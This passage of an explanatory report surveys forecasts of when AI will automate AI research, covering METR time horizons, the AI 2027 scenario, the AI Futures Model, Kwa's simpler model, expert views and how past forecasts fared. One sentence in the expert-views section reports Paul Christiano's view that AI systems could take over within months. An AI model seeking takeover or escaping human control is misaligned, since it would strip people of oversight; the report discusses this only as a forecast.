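where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls with length. Suppose *b* is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours. The model then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so a demand for more reliability delays the dates without changing the trend.

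The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly scored automatically, and that the people it timed had no more background than a new hire or freelancer. Agents do substantially worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running a set of tests. METR expects time horizons on different kinds of paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's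 standard for an employee.

Naam compared benchmark-based horizons with companies' internal data. For the best models of 1 September 2026, an extrapolation from the capability index gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's. Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR's own tests reached 27 hours only at 50% success. But even a horizon of seven hours at 80% success would be more than 30 times as long as either company's figure.

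It is also unclear what horizon automating research would require. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calling the benchmark the best available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". By August 2026, the group preferred other methods, partly because it was unsure that any finite horizon would correspond to full automation of coding. Measuring long horizons directly will also soon become impractical. Timing two people on each of 50 year-long tasks would take 200,000 hours, or 100 years of full-time work.

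So the trend is good evidence that AI will soon complete much longer programming tasks with clear answers. By October 2028, a model might finish half of such tasks that are a year long, which is a weaker achievement than replacing a researcher for a year.

### AI 2027 and the model that followed it

Structural models try to calculate how AI's help with research changes the pace of progress. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), depicts AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year but that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year comes well before the median when a forecast concentrates much of the probability in a few early years and spreads the rest over decades.

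Its successor, the AI Futures Model, has 33 inputs, including the growth of computing power and research staff, the difficulty of finding new ideas, and how quickly more capable models take over coding and acquire research taste. The AI Futures Project uses the model to estimate when three events will happen.

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
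- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every task, and could automate all white-collar work.

To date the first event, the model needs to know how far current systems are from it. Time horizons gave a poor answer, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other yardsticks, AI revenue and coding uplift. They also describe a simple uplift calculation that needs only three numbers. It assumes that the extra speed from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The time remaining is then

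5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which led to May 2028. The answer depends heavily on an uplift that nobody has measured well. With Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, the extra speed has to grow from 0.04 instead of 1, and the date moves to spring 2030. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which staff surveys at Anthropic suggest, it moves to November 2027.

The three authors' overall forecasts in August 2026 were further apart than the three yardsticks.

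| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts have also changed quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 in the spring.

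### The November update

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again after using METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. They now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

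Several methods give similar dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research at each level of automation gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. The AI Futures Model gave the earliest date, a median of February 2027, when the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched a speedup of 1.7 in November. Also requiring a speedup of just 1.2 in May made the forecast later.

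This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic and several depend on the same METR estimate. That estimate surprised the forecasters. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November, and the other two versions were less aggressive. The February date therefore comes from a small set of unusual simulations.

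When a model assigns such a low probability to an observation, the model, the observation, or both may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, it would have contributed a speedup of 1.24, which would be little reason to change the August forecasts. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model and reached no strong conclusion. The direction of their update seems right, but moving most of the probability into a single year relies heavily on one company's partly redacted data.

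### A simpler model, with a later date

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents Thomas Kwa's eight-input model. Kwa objected that changing one debatable input to the AI Futures Model, how the time-horizon trend bends, could move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

In Kwa's model, AI can do a share *f* of research tasks and people do the rest, so by Amdahl's law human labour goes 1 / (1 − *f*) times as far. Software quality *S* then grows according to

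d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

where *L* is human labour and *C* is computing power. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

The share *f* rises with effective compute, which is *C* × *S*. The most important quantity is the increase in effective compute needed to go from 50% automation to 73%, which Kwa guesses is between 4.5-fold and 67-fold. Going from 50% to 99% takes about 4.6 such increases in a row. At the start of 2026, effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year, because software was improving fivefold and computing power was growing 2.6-fold. If that rate stayed constant, going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 years if each increase were 4.5-fold, 5.1 years if it were midway through the range, and 7.5 years if it were 67-fold.

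In the full model, automation speeds up software progress, while slower growth in chips and staff after 2029 holds it back. The median date for 99% automation is 2032. METR describes several of the assumptions as deliberately conservative, such as that AI never automates all of the research or gains superhuman research taste. Even so, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

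Kwa made the forecast in February 2026, before AI-led work at Anthropic rose from 1% to 26% and before METR's assessment, so the same model would probably give an earlier date now. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on it and calls the inputs educated guesses. Kwa's most useful finding is that, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it, the date falls after 2036 only if automation is much slower and returns diminish sharply.

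That exception is broad. Progress could stall if spending on chips stopped growing and developers found no new way to turn computing power into better AI systems. A forecasting model that assumes steady inputs can't estimate how likely that is.

### What experts and companies expect

Expert judgement can account for such possibilities but is harder to check. For a study published in 2026, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting researchers to working independently, but disagreed about when. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The study is more useful for the reasons people gave than for a date,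 and a sample of 25 can't represent the whole field.

In METR's 2025 pilot forecasting study, the AI experts gave a median probability of about 20% that the pace of AI progress would triple by 2029. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic had sped up much of the way to a tripling by October 2026, although the forecast was about AI progress in general, not one company.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a roughly 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI's March 2028 target is for an automated researcher that works under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet it even if AI never becomes able to build its successor alone. Clark and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in the technology and access to evidence that outsiders lack.

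Informed people still disagree widely about timing, as reactions to METR's assessment show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. By Mowshowitz's account, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano's forecast is about a takeover rather than a level of ability, so it also depends on what AI systems try to do and how well people control them.

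Sceptics who give timelines of decades are usually forecasting a different event. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades because businesses and institutions adapt slowly, however fast the models improve. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review it was no surprise that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. Other sceptics doubt that AI research will be automated soon. They argue that progress has come mainly where answers are easy to check, that the remaining work depends on judgement, and that spending on chips can't keep growing at its recent rate.

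Epoch AI found that the measures on which AI progress has sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which gives some support to the first of these arguments. Some forecasters who are not sceptics also think a date decades away is possible. Lifland's August forecast gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive only after 2070.

### How past forecasts fared

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion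 by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on the difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

Other forecasting records are more mixed. In a survey described by Epoch AI, the median forecast for 2025 was 40% on FrontierMath, against an actual 40.7%, but about 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, forecasters expected 88% by the end of 2025 and models reached 81%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a much older survey, in which 352 AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones, and concluded that overall they had got the pace just right.

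In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 was about 65% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario predicted, and they later revised the figure to about 75%. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, but software benchmark scores and the help that AI gave researchers were behind. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. If they are right, the scenario overestimated progress on several benchmarks and underestimated AI's effect on research.

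Past underestimates are a reason to raise forecasts of similar quantities, such as benchmark scores and revenue, but they are much weaker evidence about when AI will automate research. FrontierMath problems have answers that a machine can check, so a forecaster could badly underestimate scores on them and still be right that AI won't soon choose good research problems. Forecast errors are also correlated. One unexpectedly successful training method can raise many scores at once, so dozens of forecasts that were too low may reflect only a few independent surprises.

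Many forecasters have already revised their dates, so moving their new forecasts earlier because the old ones were too late would count the same evidence twice. Forecasts of machines that surpass people at everything have not been consistently too late. Good's guess of 1978, for example, was too early by at least 48 years.

The past misses justify wider ranges. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, asked people various questions about the future of AI and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them. Similar overconfidence appeared on every question, among both optimists and sceptics.

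### Disagreements about the start and about the speed

In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029 and superintelligence about a year later. Lifland expected full automation of coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years after that. They disagreed about both when coding would be fully automated and how soon superintelligence would follow, and different evidence could change their minds on each.

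Disputes about the start are mostly about how much AI speeds up research today, how fast that help is growing, and whether benchmark results carry over to messy work. Naam's criticism is part of these disputes, as is the choice between an uplift of 1.04 and one of 2. Kwa's model also forecasts only the start, since it leaves out the superhuman research taste that could make later progress much faster.

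Forecasters disagree about how fast progress would be once AI does nearly all the research. That depends on the returns to research effort and on how much chips and training time limit progress. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their model to include the training needed before a software improvement has any effect. As a result, they now consider very fast progress after AI reaches that stage less likely, while their dates for reaching it have moved slightly earlier.

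Even Christiano, the main defender of gradual change, now expects very rapid progress soon. The November update forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2027 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI about six months later, by the end of that year. Someone could accept the first date and still expect Top-Expert-Dominating AI to take many more years, because work outside AI research often lacks quick feedback.

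The early start dates can be tested over the next two years. If no company has anything close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028, the November forecasts will have been wrong, regardless of benchmark results. The forecast speed is harder to test in advance because it applies only once AI can do nearly all of the research.
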